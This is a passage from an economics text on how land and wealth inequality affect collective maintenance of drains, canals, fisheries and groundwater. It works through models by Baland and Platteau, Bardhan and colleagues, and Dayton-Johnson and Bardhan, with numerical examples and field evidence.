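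### Goods that are useless until finished

Baland and Platteau model a drain that is useless until it is finished. They took the model from *Participation in the Construction of a Local Public Good* (Gaspart, Jabbar and colleagues, 1998), a study of such a drain in the Ghinchi watershed in the Ethiopian highlands.

Suppose a drain costs 50 and is worth 120 to the three farmers together. With equal land it is worth 40 to each, so nobody would build it alone, and nobody paying is again an equilibrium. So is any split of the 50 in which no farmer pays more than 40, because each payer knows that the drain won't be built without his share. The farmers could pay 20, 20 and 10, or 40, 10 and 0.

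If one farmer owns half the land, the drain is worth 60 to him, more than it costs, so the equilibrium without a drain disappears. Inequality has this effect only when at least one farmer's own benefit exceeds the cost. If the farmers own 40, 40 and 20 percent of the land, the drain is worth at most 48 to any of them, and the village can still end up without one.

The model predicts much less about who pays. A farmer who owns half the land might pay nothing while the two small farmers pay 25 each, since the drain is worth 30 to each small farmer. Baland and Platteau note that larger owners contribute in more of the possible equilibria and pay more on average, but that the model gives no sharper prediction.

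In Ghinchi, Gaspart and colleagues found that a farmer's personal interest in the drain strongly influenced how much he contributed, and that contributions were large enough to avoid the inefficient outcome. Baland and Platteau think that complete failure is unlikely in small, close communities. If so, the village needs a dominant landowner less than the model implies.

### When people either take part or stay away

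Some contributions are all-or-nothing. A farmer either attends the water association's meeting or doesn't, and being rich doesn't let him attend more than once. Baland and Platteau consider a case in which taking part requires the same sacrifice from everyone and each participant adds the same amount to the total benefit. The effect of inequality then depends on whether an equal share of the benefit is enough to motivate anyone to take part.

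Suppose taking part costs a farmer 10 and each participant adds 24 to the village's total benefit. If three farmers own a third of the land each, a farmer gets back only 8 from taking part, so nobody does. If two farmers own half each, a farmer gets back 12 and both take part, so concentrating the land raises participation from none to two. If each participant adds 36 instead, a farmer with a third of the land gets back 12, and all three take part. Dividing the land into a half and two quarters then reduces the return to 9 for each of the smaller owners, and they drop out.

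A poor resource with many users is more likely to resemble the case with 24, and a rich resource with few users the case with 36. Baland and Platteau connect the case with 36 to a 1986 study of India and Thailand by Easter and Palanisami, in which villages with more varied farm sizes were less likely to form water organisations. They also cite Eliana La Ferrara's finding from rural Tanzania that people in more unequal villages joined fewer informal groups. Neither correlation shows that an equal share would have been enough to bring everybody in, since unequal villages may differ from equal ones in other ways, such as how much their members trust each other.

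## Can inequality raise provision and still make the group worse off?

In the standard model, a farmer can put each unit of wealth into the canal or keep it. But much of a village's wealth is land, and a farmer can't turn a field into canal repairs or get another field by skipping a day's digging. Bardhan and colleagues build their theory on this difference. The distribution of land then affects how much rice the village grows as well as how well it maintains the canal, so a more unequal village can have a better canal and still be worse off.

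### Land and water

Some letters change their meaning here. Farmer $i$'s land is $w_i$, the work he contributes to the canal is $x_i$, and the village's total contribution is $X$. His profit is

$$f(w_i, z_i) - x_i, \qquad z_i = b x_i + cX,$$

where $f$ is his rice crop and $z_i$ is the water that reaches his land. Another unit of his work brings $b + c$ units of water to his own land and $c$ units to each neighbour's. If $b$ is zero, everyone gets the same water whoever did the work, so the canal is a pure public good. If $c$ is zero, each farmer's work helps only himself. When both are positive, the good is impure. (A negative $c$ describes overuse of a common stock.)

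Land and water are complements in this model, so extra water is worth more on a large farm than on a small one. Farming usually has decreasing returns, so doubling both the land and the water less than doubles the crop. Farmers can't buy or rent land, so each farms exactly the land he owns.

The results need only assume that richer people can borrow or lease more, which is less extreme than assuming a complete absence of land markets. There is decent evidence for this. In *Land Rental Markets*, Acampora, Casaburi and Willis (2025) subsidised randomly chosen landowners in western Kenya to rent out land. Most of the rentals continued after the subsidy ended, and output rose, which suggests that the market had been failing to move land to the people who could use it best. The renters did better partly because they were more productive and chose more valuable crops, so the experiment doesn't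 show that small farms make better use of an extra field than large ones. As evidence that they do, Bardhan and colleagues cite Berry and Cline's 1979 estimate that distributing land equitably could raise food production by 20 to 30 percent.

### Why only the larger landowners work on the canal

Suppose three farmers own 120 units of land between them, and each farmer's crop is

$$f(w, z) = 10\,w^{1/4} z^{1/2}.$$

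This is a Cobb-Douglas function with decreasing returns, because its exponents add up to less than one. If $b$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.8, a unit of work brings one unit of water to the farmer who does it and 0.8 units to each neighbour.

A farmer keeps working until another unit of water adds only one unit to his crop. That happens when he has $z^*(w) = 25\sqrt{w}$ units of water, so a farmer with more land wants more water. He works only if his neighbours' work brings him less than $z^*(w)$.

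If the farmers own 80, 20 and 20 units of land, the largest landowner wants 224 units of water and does 224 units of work. This work also brings each neighbour 179 units of water. Each neighbour wants only 112, so neither works, and neither would start unless they owned more than about 51 units of land.

In general, a contributor works just enough to make up the difference between the water he wants and the water he gets from the total, which means that $x_i = (z^*(w_i) - cX)/b$. Adding this up over the $m$ contributors gives

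$$X = \frac{z^*(w_1) + \dots + z^*(w_m)}{b + mc}.$$

Once the small landowners have stopped working, transferring more of their land to the large landowner can't reduce their work any further. It increases his work, because water is worth more to him when he has more land. This is how Olson's argument for inequality appears in the model.

While everyone is still working, inequality has the opposite effect. A farmer with four times as much land wants only twice as much water, so farmers who lose land cut their work by more than those who gain it increase theirs. If the farmers own 50, 35 and 35 units instead of 40 each, total work falls from 182.4 to 181.8. The drop is tiny, but under neutrality there would be none, and Olson would expect a rise. The effect depends on how fast extra water loses its value on large farms compared with small ones. Bardhan and colleagues show that the total never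 rises for the production functions economists use most, and that it falls when those functions have decreasing returns.

### A better canal and smaller profits

| Land | Total work $X$ | Profits | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 182 | 255, 255, 255 | 766 |
| 60, 30, 30 | 194 | 194, 291, 291 | 776 |
| 80, 20, 20 | 224 | 224, 283, 283 | 789 |
| 100, 10, 10 | 250 | 250, 251, 251 | 753 |
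| 120, 0, 0 | 274 | 274, 0, 0 | 274 |

(The figures are rounded.)

When the land is divided into 100, 10 and 10, total work on the canal is more than a third higher than when the three farmers have equal land, but all three are worse off. The big landowner has ten times as much land as either neighbour but earns slightly less than they do, because he does all the work.

To see why, suppose the farmers own 60, 30 and 30 units of land, and one unit moves from the small farms to the large one. That unit would grow 2.4 units of rice on a small farm but only 1.6 on the large one, so the village directly loses 0.8. The large landowner then works 1.6 units more, and the extra water grows another 2.4 units of rice on his neighbours' land. His own extra harvest roughly offsets his extra effort, since he was already working until another unit of work was worth exactly the effort to him. Overall, the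 village gains 1.6.

If the farmers own 100, 10 and 10, the same move directly reduces the rice harvest by 5.0 units, because the small farms have so little land. The extra water adds only 1.3 units. The best division lies in between, at about 77, 21.5 and 21.5, with a joint surplus of 790.

That isn't much more than the 766 under equality. If the farmers kept 40 units each and all did the efficient amount of work, the joint surplus would be 1,233. So in this village, redistributing land is a poor substitute for an agreement to do more work.

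### Equality within groups, inequality between them

Bardhan and colleagues' main result is that, for a fixed number of contributors, joint surplus is highest when all the contributors own the same amount of land and all the non-contributors own the same smaller amount.

The example shows both parts. If the farmers own 80, 30 and 10 units, the canal gets the same 224 units of work as with 80, 20 and 20, but the joint surplus is 774 instead of 789 because the smallest farm is short of land. Equality among contributors also improves the canal. When the farmers own 60, 40 and 20, the first two work and the joint surplus is 773. Giving those two 50 each raises total work from 195 to 196 and the surplus to 776.

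It's harder to say whether there should be any inequality between the groups, and if so how much. For a pure public good, full equality is never best, for much the same reason as in the standard model. Only the largest landowner works, and when the farms are nearly equal, giving him slightly more land has almost no downside and benefits his neighbours. At the other extreme, if each farmer's work helps only himself, equality is always best.

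With an impure good, either equality or inequality can give the group the larger surplus. In the example, four fifths of the water that a farmer's work brings him also reaches each neighbour. If we cut this to half by setting $b$ and $c$ to 0.5, equality becomes the best division, with a surplus of 712 against 671 for a division of 80, 20 and 20. Bardhan and colleagues prove that equality is best whenever $c$ is small enough or $b$ is large enough, but between these extremes they have only numerical examples with two farmers.

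Field studies often find that unequal groups do worse. Bardhan and colleagues cite one example, Khwaja's 2004 study of 132 community-maintained infrastructure projects in northern Pakistan. The model could explain such a finding if most members were still contributing, but Bardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the real mechanism may be different. Unequal groups may find it harder to negotiate and to settle conflicts, and the model includes neither process.

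### What changes with constant returns

Decreasing returns mean that concentrating land in one large farm reduces the total crop. To see how much the result depends on decreasing returns, suppose the crop is instead $2\sqrt{wz}$, so that doubling both land and water exactly doubles it. With $b$ at 0.2 and $c$ at 0.8 again, each farmer now wants as many units of water as he has units of land.

As long as everyone works, total work is 46 and the joint surplus is 194 however the farmers divide the land. This neutrality is weaker than in the standard model because individual profits change. With 40 units of land each, every farmer earns 65. If they own 44, 38 and 38, the largest landowner does most of the work and earns only 53, while his neighbours earn 71 each.

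Once the small landowners stop working, further inequality can help everyone. If the three hold 80, 20 and 20 units of land, total work rises to 80, the large landowner earns 80 and each neighbour earns 72. Each neighbour has half as much land as under equality but is still better off. Bardhan and colleagues prove that, with constant returns, equality never maximises joint surplus for a pure or impure public good. Everyone can gain in this way even with only two farmers, whereas the transfers that Cornes and Sandler studied in the standard model need at least three people.

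Giving one farmer everything is still a bad idea. He would earn 120 and the others nothing, so the joint surplus would be 120, well below 194. A well-kept canal can water three farms at once, and a village with only one farm wastes most of that advantage.

### Why the result differs from neutrality and from Olson

Neutrality holds again if the good is pure and farmers can convert land into work, or can trade land and hire out their labour at fixed prices. Warr's proof then applies, because a contributor who loses land can work less on the canal and use the labour he saves to restore his farm, whereas without trade his farm would stay small. For an impure good, neutrality requires both free conversion and a condition on the production function, such as the best ratio of land to water being the same on farms of every size.

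The disagreement with Olson has a different source. In the linear share model, the total benefit $V(G)$ is the same whoever owns the land, so concentrating ownership does not in itself make the village worse off. Here the total crop depends on who has the land, because decreasing returns mean that extra land adds less to the crop on a large farm than on a small one. Olson was also considering pure public goods, the case where $b$ is zero. Only the largest landowner works in that case, so there is no second contributor whose effort inequality could discourage.

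Karaivanov (2009), in *Heterogeneity, returns to scale, and collective action*, found that when production of the shared good itself has decreasing returns, more unequal resources raise the expected amount of the good. With increasing returns, inequality raises that amount in groups with low average resources and reduces it in those with high average resources. These results are about provision, not joint surplus.

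It also matters that land and water are complements. Suppose the farmers instead own water from private wells, which can replace canal water. The farmer with the smallest well then has the most reason to maintain the canal, so the poorest farmer does the work and the richest benefits without working. If the poorest farmer loses a unit of well water to a richer neighbour, he makes up for it by working more on the canal, and the neighbour gains both the well water and the extra canal water. Bardhan and colleagues find that joint surplus can then rise or fall.

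### Neighbours who meet again

The results above are for farmers who choose only once. Bardhan and Singh (2004), in *Inequality, Coalitions and Collective Action*, study a repeated game in which people also own capital they can't transfer. Members can cooperate to produce an input such as irrigation more efficiently, but any of them can cheat by working less and taking everything the others produce. Cheating ends the cooperation permanently. Poor members are the most tempted to cheat, because what they can take is large compared with what they earn by cooperating.

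Suppose land and water matter equally for the crop, cooperation doubles the return to work, and farmers value next year's income at 80 percent of this year's. Bardhan and Singh's condition then implies that two farmers can keep cooperating only if the richer one owns no more than 2.25 times as much land as the poorer. If they own 80 and 40 units, cooperation can last. If the poorer farmer loses 5 units to the richer one, the ratio rises to about 2.4 and the poorer farmer cheats. The richer farmer now has 85 units, but without cooperation he earns only a little over half of what he earned with 80.

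## Why might moderate inequality be worse than either extreme?

A farmer who becomes poorer may stop doing his part for a shared resource, as the poorer farmer did in Bardhan and Singh's game. But if people are overusing the resource, a poorer user can also do less damage to it. Which effect is stronger may depend on how unequal the group already is. In some models, a moderately unequal group does worse than either a group of equals or a group with one dominant member.

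### When the poor can't afford more boats

Baland and Platteau (1997), in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons*, asked whether inequality makes people use an unregulated common resource more efficiently. They concluded that inequality could increase or reduce efficiency, but in one of their cases it clearly increases it.

Suppose some fishers share a lagoon. If they send out $B$ boats in all, they catch $Y(B)$ fish, and every boat catches the same number. A fisher with $b_i$ boats on the water gets the share $s_i = b_i/B$ of the catch. Unlike a farmer's share of the irrigated land, this share grows when he works harder. If boats cost nothing to run, he keeps adding them until

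$$(1-s_i)\,\frac{Y}{B} + s_i\,Y' = 0.$$

Here $Y/B$ is the average catch of a boat, and $Y'$ is what one more boat adds to the total catch. An extra boat brings its owner the average catch, but some of those fish would otherwise have gone to boats already on the water. The owner considers only the loss to his own boats. Since the average catch is positive, $Y'$ must be negative in equilibrium, so the fishers would catch more with fewer boats.

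Wealth doesn't appear in this condition. Baland and Platteau add it as a limit on the number of boats, because a fisher can send out only as many as he can buy with his own money or a loan.

Suppose three fishers can afford 60 boats between them, and each boat catches $60 - B$ fish when $B$ boats are in use. The total catch would be highest with 30 boats.

| Boats each can afford | Boats each sends out | Total boats | Catch of each fisher | Total catch |
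|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 15, 15, 15 | 45 | 225, 225, 225 | 675 |
| 34, 20, 6 | 18, 18, 6 | 42 | 324, 324, 108 | 756 |
| 48, 6, 6 | 24, 6, 6 | 36 | 576, 144, 144 | 864 |
| 60, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0 | 30 | 900, 0, 0 | 900 |

When each fisher can afford 20 boats, small transfers have no effect, because nobody is using all the boats he can afford. Once one fisher can afford only 6, he has to put away 9 boats, and the other two launch only 3 more each. They don't replace all 9 because each now owns a larger share of the boats on the water, so more of an extra boat's catch comes at the expense of his other boats. A fisher who owns the whole fleet bears all of that loss and launches 30 boats, the efficient number.

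The poor lose in every row of this table, but Baland and Platteau note that such a transfer can sometimes make everyone better off. Five fishers who can each afford 12 boats send out 10 each and catch 100 fish each. If a transfer leaves four of them able to afford only 8 boats each and the fifth able to afford 28, the four send out 8 each and the fifth sends out 14. The four then catch 112 fish each, and the fifth catches 196.

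### When restraint has increasing returns

This argument relies on decreasing returns, meaning that each extra boat adds less to the catch than the one before. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan, summarising the 1997 results, note that the effect of inequality is ambiguous with increasing returns. Increasing returns can arise if, for example, a fish stock can't recover once it falls below a minimum size. Sparing fish then helps only if enough are spared to keep the stock above that size.

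To see how inequality can either raise or lower contributions, suppose that keeping $H$ boats in harbour for a season improves later catches by $H^2/25$. The fishers divide this benefit in proportion to the boats they own, and each boat in harbour costs its owner 1. If three fishers own 20 boats each, there are two equilibria: they keep all 60 boats in harbour, for a benefit of 144, or they keep none there, because a fisher who kept 20 boats in harbour alone would lose 20 and get back about 5.

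If they own 40, 10 and 10 boats instead, the largest fisher keeps his boats in harbour regardless of what the others do. His 40 boats produce a benefit of 64, and his two-thirds share, about 43, is more than the 40 he gives up by not fishing. Each small fisher would get back at most 7 from keeping 10 boats in harbour, so both go fishing. The village ends up with 40 boats in harbour, which is better than the bad outcome under equality but worse than the good one.

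### Two fishers and two seasons

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan look more closely at when fishers will leave fish for later. In their model, two fishers share a stock of $F$ fish over two seasons. Each decides how much of his capacity to use in each season. Each unit used catches one fish if there are enough, and otherwise the fishers divide the fish in proportion to the capacity they use. The fish that remain after the first season multiply by a factor $\gamma$ before the second. A fisher with $w_i$ units of capacity can use all of them in both seasons. The fishers' joint capacity $W$ is enough to catch even the fully grown stock.

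Nobody has a reason to spare fish in the second season, so both fishers use everything they have, and fisher $i$ gets the share $s_i = w_i/W$. The only real decision comes in the first season. A fish left in the water becomes $\gamma$ fish, of which he will get $s_i\gamma$. If the other fisher is holding back, he should do the same when

$$s_i\,\gamma \ge 1.$$

Suppose there are 100 fish, the stock quadruples if left alone, and the fishers together can catch up to 400. A fisher then needs at least a quarter of that capacity to have a reason to wait. The table shows the equilibrium with the largest total catch for each distribution of capacity.

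| Larger fisher's share | Capacities | First season | Catches | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200, 200 | Both wait | 200, 200 | 400 |
| 75% | 300, 100 | Both wait | 300, 100 | 400 |
| 80% | 320, 80 | Both fish | 80, 20 | 100 |
| 81.25% | 325, 75 | Only the smaller fishes | 81, 94 | 175 |
| 90% | 360, 40 | Only the smaller fishes | 216, 64 | 280 |
| 100% | 400, 0 | The sole owner waits | 400, 0 | 400 |

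As long as the larger fisher has no more than 75 percent of the fishing capacity, inequality changes who gets the fish but not how many there are. Just beyond that share, a fish the smaller fisher leaves in the water is worth less to him than one he catches, so he starts fishing at once.

The larger fisher would still like to wait. With 80 percent of the capacity, he would get 3.2 fish later for each fish he left in the first season. But his neighbour can take 80 of the 100 fish in that season. The remaining 20 would grow to 80, and the larger fisher would get 64 of them. If he also fishes in the first season, he gets 80 percent of the original 100, or 80 fish. So he fishes too, and no fish are left to grow.

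He waits whatever his neighbour does only if the leftovers grow back to at least the original stock. If the neighbour's capacity is $w_j$, this means

$$\gamma\,(F - w_j) \ge F.$$

In the example, the total catch jumps from 100 to 175 fish once the larger fisher has 81.25 percent of the capacity, because his neighbour can then catch no more than 75. Every further unit of capacity that moves to the larger fisher adds 3 fish to the total, because his neighbour takes one fewer in the first season and that fish becomes four. At the jump, the smaller fisher catches more than the larger one, though he has less than a quarter of the other's capacity. This is a fairly severe case of what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

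The result was different in the lagoon because it had only one season. Nobody there was saving fish for the future, so making a fisher poorer could only reduce the harm he did. In the two-season fishery, making a fisher poorer also removes his reason to wait. Once he has stopped waiting, making him even poorer only reduces the harm he does, as in the lagoon.

### Would equal fishers really wait?

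Near equality there is also a bad equilibrium. Suppose each fisher has 200 units of capacity and one expects the other to fish at full capacity. No fish will be left if he waits, so he fishes too, and each ends up with 50 fish instead of 200. Both fishing at full capacity remains an equilibrium until the larger fisher has 81.25 percent of the total capacity.

The U-shape therefore depends on the fishers trusting each other enough to wait when waiting is worthwhile. If they always expected the worst, the total catch would be 100 at every level of inequality up to 81.25 percent and would rise after that. More inequality would never reduce the catch, so Olson would be right about such a group.

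### How wide is the bad range?

The bad range is narrow in the example, at 75 to about 81 percent, because the joint capacity is the smallest that the model allows. If the fishers had 800 units between them, the smaller one would still stop waiting when his share fell below a quarter. But the larger one would need about 91 percent before he waited regardless of what his neighbour did, because below that his neighbour could still take more than 75 fish. The bad range would then run from 75 to about 91 percent, so moderate inequality is more dangerous when a fleet is far too big for its fishing ground.

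Slow growth also makes waiting harder. Everyone can have a large enough share to make waiting worthwhile only if the stock multiplies by at least the number of fishers. Two fishers need it to double. This is less demanding than Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan admit it may sound, because the second season stands for everything after the first, up to the fishers' economic horizon. They suggest that poorer people may discount the future more heavily. For a poor fisher, this would have the same effect as a slower-growing stock, so he would stop waiting before his share fell to a quarter.

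With more fishers, even a little inequality can rule out full restraint. If there are four fishers and the stock quadruples, all of them will wait only if each has exactly a quarter of the capacity. Some fishers may still wait when others don't, and making wealth more equal in such a group can sharply reduce the total catch. Suppose three fishers have 340, 30 and 30 units of capacity. The two small fishers take 60 fish in the first season, the large one waits, and the total catch is 220. If 20 units pass from the large fisher to one of the small ones, the small fishers can together take 80 fish. The large fisher then no longer benefits from waiting, and the total catch falls to 100.

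(These results also assume that nobody can take his boats elsewhere and that the fishers have not agreed on quotas.)

### Drilling deeper than the neighbour

The fishers in these models can't choose how much capacity to own. In *Does Inequality Lead to Greater Efficiency in the Use of Local Commons?* (Aggarwal and Narayan, 2000), users first invest in capacity, and they may do so partly to push out a rival.

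The main example is groundwater in India, where landowners may drill on their own land and pump as much as they like. Deep wells are expensive, but subsidised electricity makes pumping cheap, and water tables have fallen quickly. Farmers with shallow wells, who are usually the smaller landowners, have had to stop pumping.

In the model, two farmers choose how deep to drill and then pump from the same aquifer for as long as their wells reach the water. They differ only in how much they pay for credit, and therefore in how much a deeper well costs them. Pumping a unit of water costs $c/X$, where $X$ is the stock of water in the ground, because a farmer has to lift the water further when less is left.

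Consider first a single owner with a well that is deep enough. He lets the stock fall until

$$\delta\left(p - \frac{c}{X}\right) = \frac{c\,r}{X^2},$$

where $p$ is the price of water, $r$ is the yearly recharge and $\delta$ is the discount rate. The left side is the yearly return he could earn on the profit from selling one more unit now. The right side is how much he saves on pumping each year by leaving that unit in the ground. If $p$ is 1, $c$ and $r$ are both 10, and $\delta$ is 5 percent, he stops at a stock of 50. This is also the socially efficient level in the model.

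Two equal farmers each pump half the recharge, and each counts only the savings on his own half. They let the stock fall to 37. They also drill deeper than they will ever need to, because otherwise either could drill a little deeper, lower the water below the other's well and have the aquifer to himself.

Now let credit become cheaper for one farmer and more expensive for the other, while the average cost stays the same.

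| Gap in credit costs | What the farmers do | Stock of water |
|---|---|---|
| None or small | Both stay, with wells deeper than they need | 37 |
| Moderate | The poorer farmer gives up on staying, and the richer one drains the water to just below his well | Below 37 |
| Large | The same, but the poorer farmer's well is shallower | Between 37 and 50 |
| Very large | The poorer farmer's well runs dry before the water reaches the level that a sole owner prefers | 50 |

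When credit becomes expensive enough, it is no longer worthwhile for the poorer farmer to drill a well deep enough to stay. He drills a cheaper, shallower one and pumps what he can before it runs dry. To push him out, the richer farmer has to lower the water below that well and keep it there. At first, this level is lower than the one at which two equal farmers would settle. As the gap in costs grows, the poorer farmer drills a shallower well, and the richer one can push him out with less damage to the aquifer.

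The outcome depends on drilling costs as well as the water that remains. Unequal farmers spend less on drilling in total than equal ones because they no longer both build excess depth. When inequality is moderate, this saving partly offsets the loss of water.

Aggarwal and Narayan use their result to question whether a government that controls credit should try to protect a resource by lending mostly to a few users, a policy the lagoon model seems to support. They think a highly unequal distribution of credit may be politically impossible, and a moderately unequal one could leave less water than equal lending would.

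Baland and Platteau praise the model for including investment and time, but it is one of the models that use unequal costs to represent unequal wealth, and they doubt the two are equivalent. They consider poor farmers who pay the moneylender the same rate however poor they become, and rich farmers whose rate doesn't change because they can already borrow as much as they like from banks. A transfer from poor to rich would then push some poorer farmers out of the formal credit market and raise their costs without lowering anyone else's.

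This objection matters because a U-shape in credit costs doesn't establish a U-shape in wealth. In the groundwater model, the damage starts only when credit becomes too expensive for the poorer farmer. If he borrows from the moneylender at a fixed rate, losing wealth may never push him past that point, but if he is about to lose access to bank loans, a small loss of wealth could be enough.

### Is there a U-shape in the field?

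There is only weak evidence that moderate inequality is worse than either extreme. For 48 irrigation groups in Tamil Nadu, Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report a U-shape only when cooperation is measured by the absence of quarrels, which is only loosely related to how much people contribute. Canal maintenance, a much closer measure of contributions, showed no U-shape. *Water Community* (2000), a chapter based on a survey in the same state, reports less cooperation where landholding was more unequal.

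*Determinants of collective action on the local commons* (Dayton-Johnson, 2000) studied 54 irrigation systems in central Mexico and measured maintenance by the condition of the canal banks, the repair of field intakes and the control of leaks. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that the square of the Gini coefficient had a positive effect in two of the three statistical models, which suggests that high inequality may improve maintenance. But unequal groups were more likely to allocate water in proportion to land, and groups with this rule maintained their canals less well. When this indirect effect is included, inequality was associated with worse maintenance overall. Poor maintenance is unlikely to have caused the inequality, because Mexico's agrarian reform had essentially frozen the distribution of land.

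Khwaja's study of village infrastructure in northern Pakistan gives the clearest support for a U-shape. According to Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, it found that maintenance first got worse and then better as landholding became more unequal. The same happened as households' gains from a project became more unequal. But this is one study, and it covers roads and other infrastructure as well as irrigation.

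In the fishery model, the curve turns upward only when one person owns so much that he will conserve whatever the others do. This may be one reason why researchers seldom find the upward part. The Indian groups averaged 53 households and the Mexican ones 123, and it's hard to imagine one household among so many owning four fifths of the land. Most real groups may be unequal enough to discourage their poorer members but not nearly unequal enough to have such an owner.

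Forests show a different pattern. Alix-Garcia, in *An exploration of the positive effect of inequality on common property forests*, studied 350 Mexican communities whose members clear common forest for crops and pasture. Her 2007 work had found that communities with more unequal landholding lost less forest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the Gini coefficient went with nearly 60 hectares less forest loss between 1994 and 2000, when the average loss was 234 hectares. She tested for a curved relationship and found no significant one.

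The later study found that poorer members of unequal communities were less likely to use the commons. Alix-Garcia argues that cleared land is worth little to someone without cattle or other inputs to put on it, so when wealth becomes more unequal, the poor clear less and the rich don't clear enough extra to make up for it. Something similar happens in the lagoon. She also found some circumstantial evidence against another explanation, that the rich keep the poor off the commons.

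## What happens when the wealthy can leave?

A dominant fisher leaves fish in the water because most of the later catch will be his. He has less reason to wait if he can empty the fishing ground this season and then take his boats elsewhere. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan add this possibility to their two-season fishery. A fisher can now use his full capacity in the first season, leave, and earn an amount $e(w_i)$ somewhere else. If the other fisher is holding back, he does the same only when

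$$s_i\,\gamma F \;\ge\; \min(w_i, F) + e(w_i).$$

The left side is his share of the fully grown stock, and the right side is what he can catch today plus the value of his exit option.

In the earlier example, 100 fish quadruple if left alone and the two fishers have 400 units of capacity between them, so a fisher's later catch equals his capacity. Suppose each unit can earn 0.3 elsewhere. A fisher with 200 units gets 200 by waiting and 160 by catching the 100 fish now and earning 60 elsewhere, so he waits. The break-even capacity is about 143, up from 100 when nobody could leave.

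Two equal fishers therefore still conserve. But if they have 260 and 140 units, the smaller fisher would get 140 by waiting and 142 by leaving, so he fishes at once. He can catch the whole stock by himself, so the larger fisher would save nothing by waiting and fishes at once too. Counting their outside earnings, they end up with 143 and 77 instead of 260 and 140, so both would be better off if neither could leave.

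The option also widens the range in which inequality does harm. No fish survive the first season when the larger fisher has between about 64 and 89 percent of the capacity, compared with 75 to about 81 percent without the option. The upper end rises because the larger fisher can now earn something elsewhere too, so he waits on his own only if his neighbour can take no more than 45 fish.

If the outside return is above 0.5, even equal fishers deplete the stock. At 0.6, each could get 220 by fishing and leaving while the other waited, so both do it and get 170 each instead of the 200 they would have got if both had waited. A sole owner would still wait, because waiting would give him 400 instead of 340. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan conclude that when the average fisher is below the break-even capacity, only greater inequality can produce full conservation.

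Above 0.75, a sole owner would also take his 100 fish and leave. This may not be a mistake, because the boats earn more elsewhere than the fish would by growing. It's a loss mainly for people who can't leave, and the model has no such people once one fisher owns everything.

### Who defects first?

With a return of 0.3, the poorer fisher gave up on waiting. When his capacity falls from 200 to 140, his gain from waiting instead of fishing at once falls from 100 to 40, while the value of leaving falls only from 60 to 42, so leaving is now worth more than waiting. The effect is even stronger with a job that pays everyone the same, because its value doesn't fall at all as a fisher gets poorer. The richer fisher defects first only if the value of leaving rises fast enough with wealth, or if he is the only one who can leave.

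The table shows how much capacity the larger fisher can have before full conservation stops being an equilibrium.

| Value of leaving | Who can leave | Larger fisher's limit | Who defects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 300 | Smaller |
| 30, whatever the capacity | Both | 270 | Smaller |
| 0.3 per unit | Both | 257 | Smaller |
| Capacity squared, divided by 420 | Both | 236 | Smaller |
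| Capacity squared, divided by 420 | Larger only | 256 | Larger |
| 1.5 for each unit above 150 | Both | 250 | Larger |

In the fifth row, a larger fisher with 260 units would get about 261 by fishing and leaving while his neighbour waited, slightly more than the 260 he would get by staying. His neighbour, who has 140 units and can't leave, would prefer to wait but has to take what he can because the larger fisher won't wait. The larger fisher ends up with 226 and the smaller one with 35, so both lose, but the smaller one loses much more.

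In the fourth row, the value of leaving grows faster than wealth, yet the smaller fisher still defects first when both can leave, so faster growth alone doesn't guarantee that the larger fisher defects first. In the last row, leaving is worth nothing to anyone with 150 units or less, perhaps because a small boat can't reach the next fishing ground, and the larger fisher defects first.

The limit also depends on who has the option. If only the larger fisher could earn the 0.3 per unit, the limit would stay at 300, because he always has more than the 143 units that make waiting worthwhile.

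Economists call an option *concave* if each extra unit of wealth adds less to its value than the one before, and *convex* if each adds more. With concave options, Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan find that a sole owner conserves whenever the fishery is worth more than what he could earn by emptying it and leaving. When both fishers have the same convex option, they find that if any division of capacity between the two allows full conservation, an equal division does. Inequality is then never needed to save the fish, and extreme inequality may fail to save them. With the squared option, an owner of all 400 units would get 481 by leaving, so the upward half of the U-shape disappears.

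Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan say that the realistic shape of the exit option is an empirical question. A savings account pays the same rate on every unit, so its value is proportional to wealth. But people who can't borrow may have to save enough before they can take up an opportunity, which would make the exit option convex at low levels of wealth.

### Trawlers, herds and charcoal

Many field studies describe rich users who leave. Baland and Platteau contrast industrial vessels such as bottom trawlers, which can move to other waters, with small boats that depend on the local catch. They also report that herd owners who live elsewhere limit their use of village pastures much less than residents do. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe a Senegalese forest that the Mouride, a nationwide religious organisation, cleared to grow groundnuts. Its leaders could open up new land once the soil was exhausted,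 but the peasants and herders who had previously used the forest could not.

The rich sometimes lose interest in a shared resource without leaving. In western Rajasthan, some large landowners acquired grazing land of their own when villages privatised part of their pastures. They could then grow most of their fodder or buy it, and tended not to care how the village managed the remaining pasture.

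Some poor users also have little stake in a place, like the charcoal-makers in Baland and Platteau's Ugandan forest. In another part of Senegal, refugees from Guinea, who were more likely than other peasants to be landless, cut too many trees to make charcoal for the cities. These cases fit the model less well. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson suggest that such migrants have already used their exit option by leaving their previous home, and are careless because they have no ties to the new one. But poor migrants may still care about the place they left. Baland and Platteau note that when jobs elsewhere are risky, migrants want to keep their assets at home in good condition as something to fall back on.

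Absent owners' herds may damage the pasture for another reason. *Heterogeneity is not necessarily bad*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), quotes a study of the hired herders who look after such owners' animals. These herders are overworked, have low status and don't own the animals, so they have little reason to get involved in managing the pasture. An owner who lived far away but had no other income might therefore cause much the same damage.

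### Farmers with jobs in town

Studies of many irrigation systems give broader evidence, though they measure outside opportunities rather crudely. In the Tamil Nadu study, farmers in villages with better links to towns, such as a bus or a telephone, maintained their canals less well and broke the water rules more often. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that these links don't measure how unequally the opportunities were distributed.

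For *The Conditions of Collective Action for Local Commons Management*, Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi surveyed 46 irrigators' associations in 25 Philippine irrigation systems in 1998. The national irrigation agency was short of money and was handing over much of its work to farmers. For each association, the survey recorded whether farmers cleaned the canals together, coordinated their planting dates, took turns with the water and organised monitoring. Fujita and colleagues combined the four answers into a score and called an association active if it scored above average.

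Non-farming households made up 16 percent of households in the territories of active associations and 34 percent in those of inactive ones. The relationship remained statistically significant after Fujita and colleagues controlled for water supply, association size and several other conditions. They think farmers who can easily find other work are harder to hold to an agreement because they don't expect to deal with the same neighbours indefinitely.

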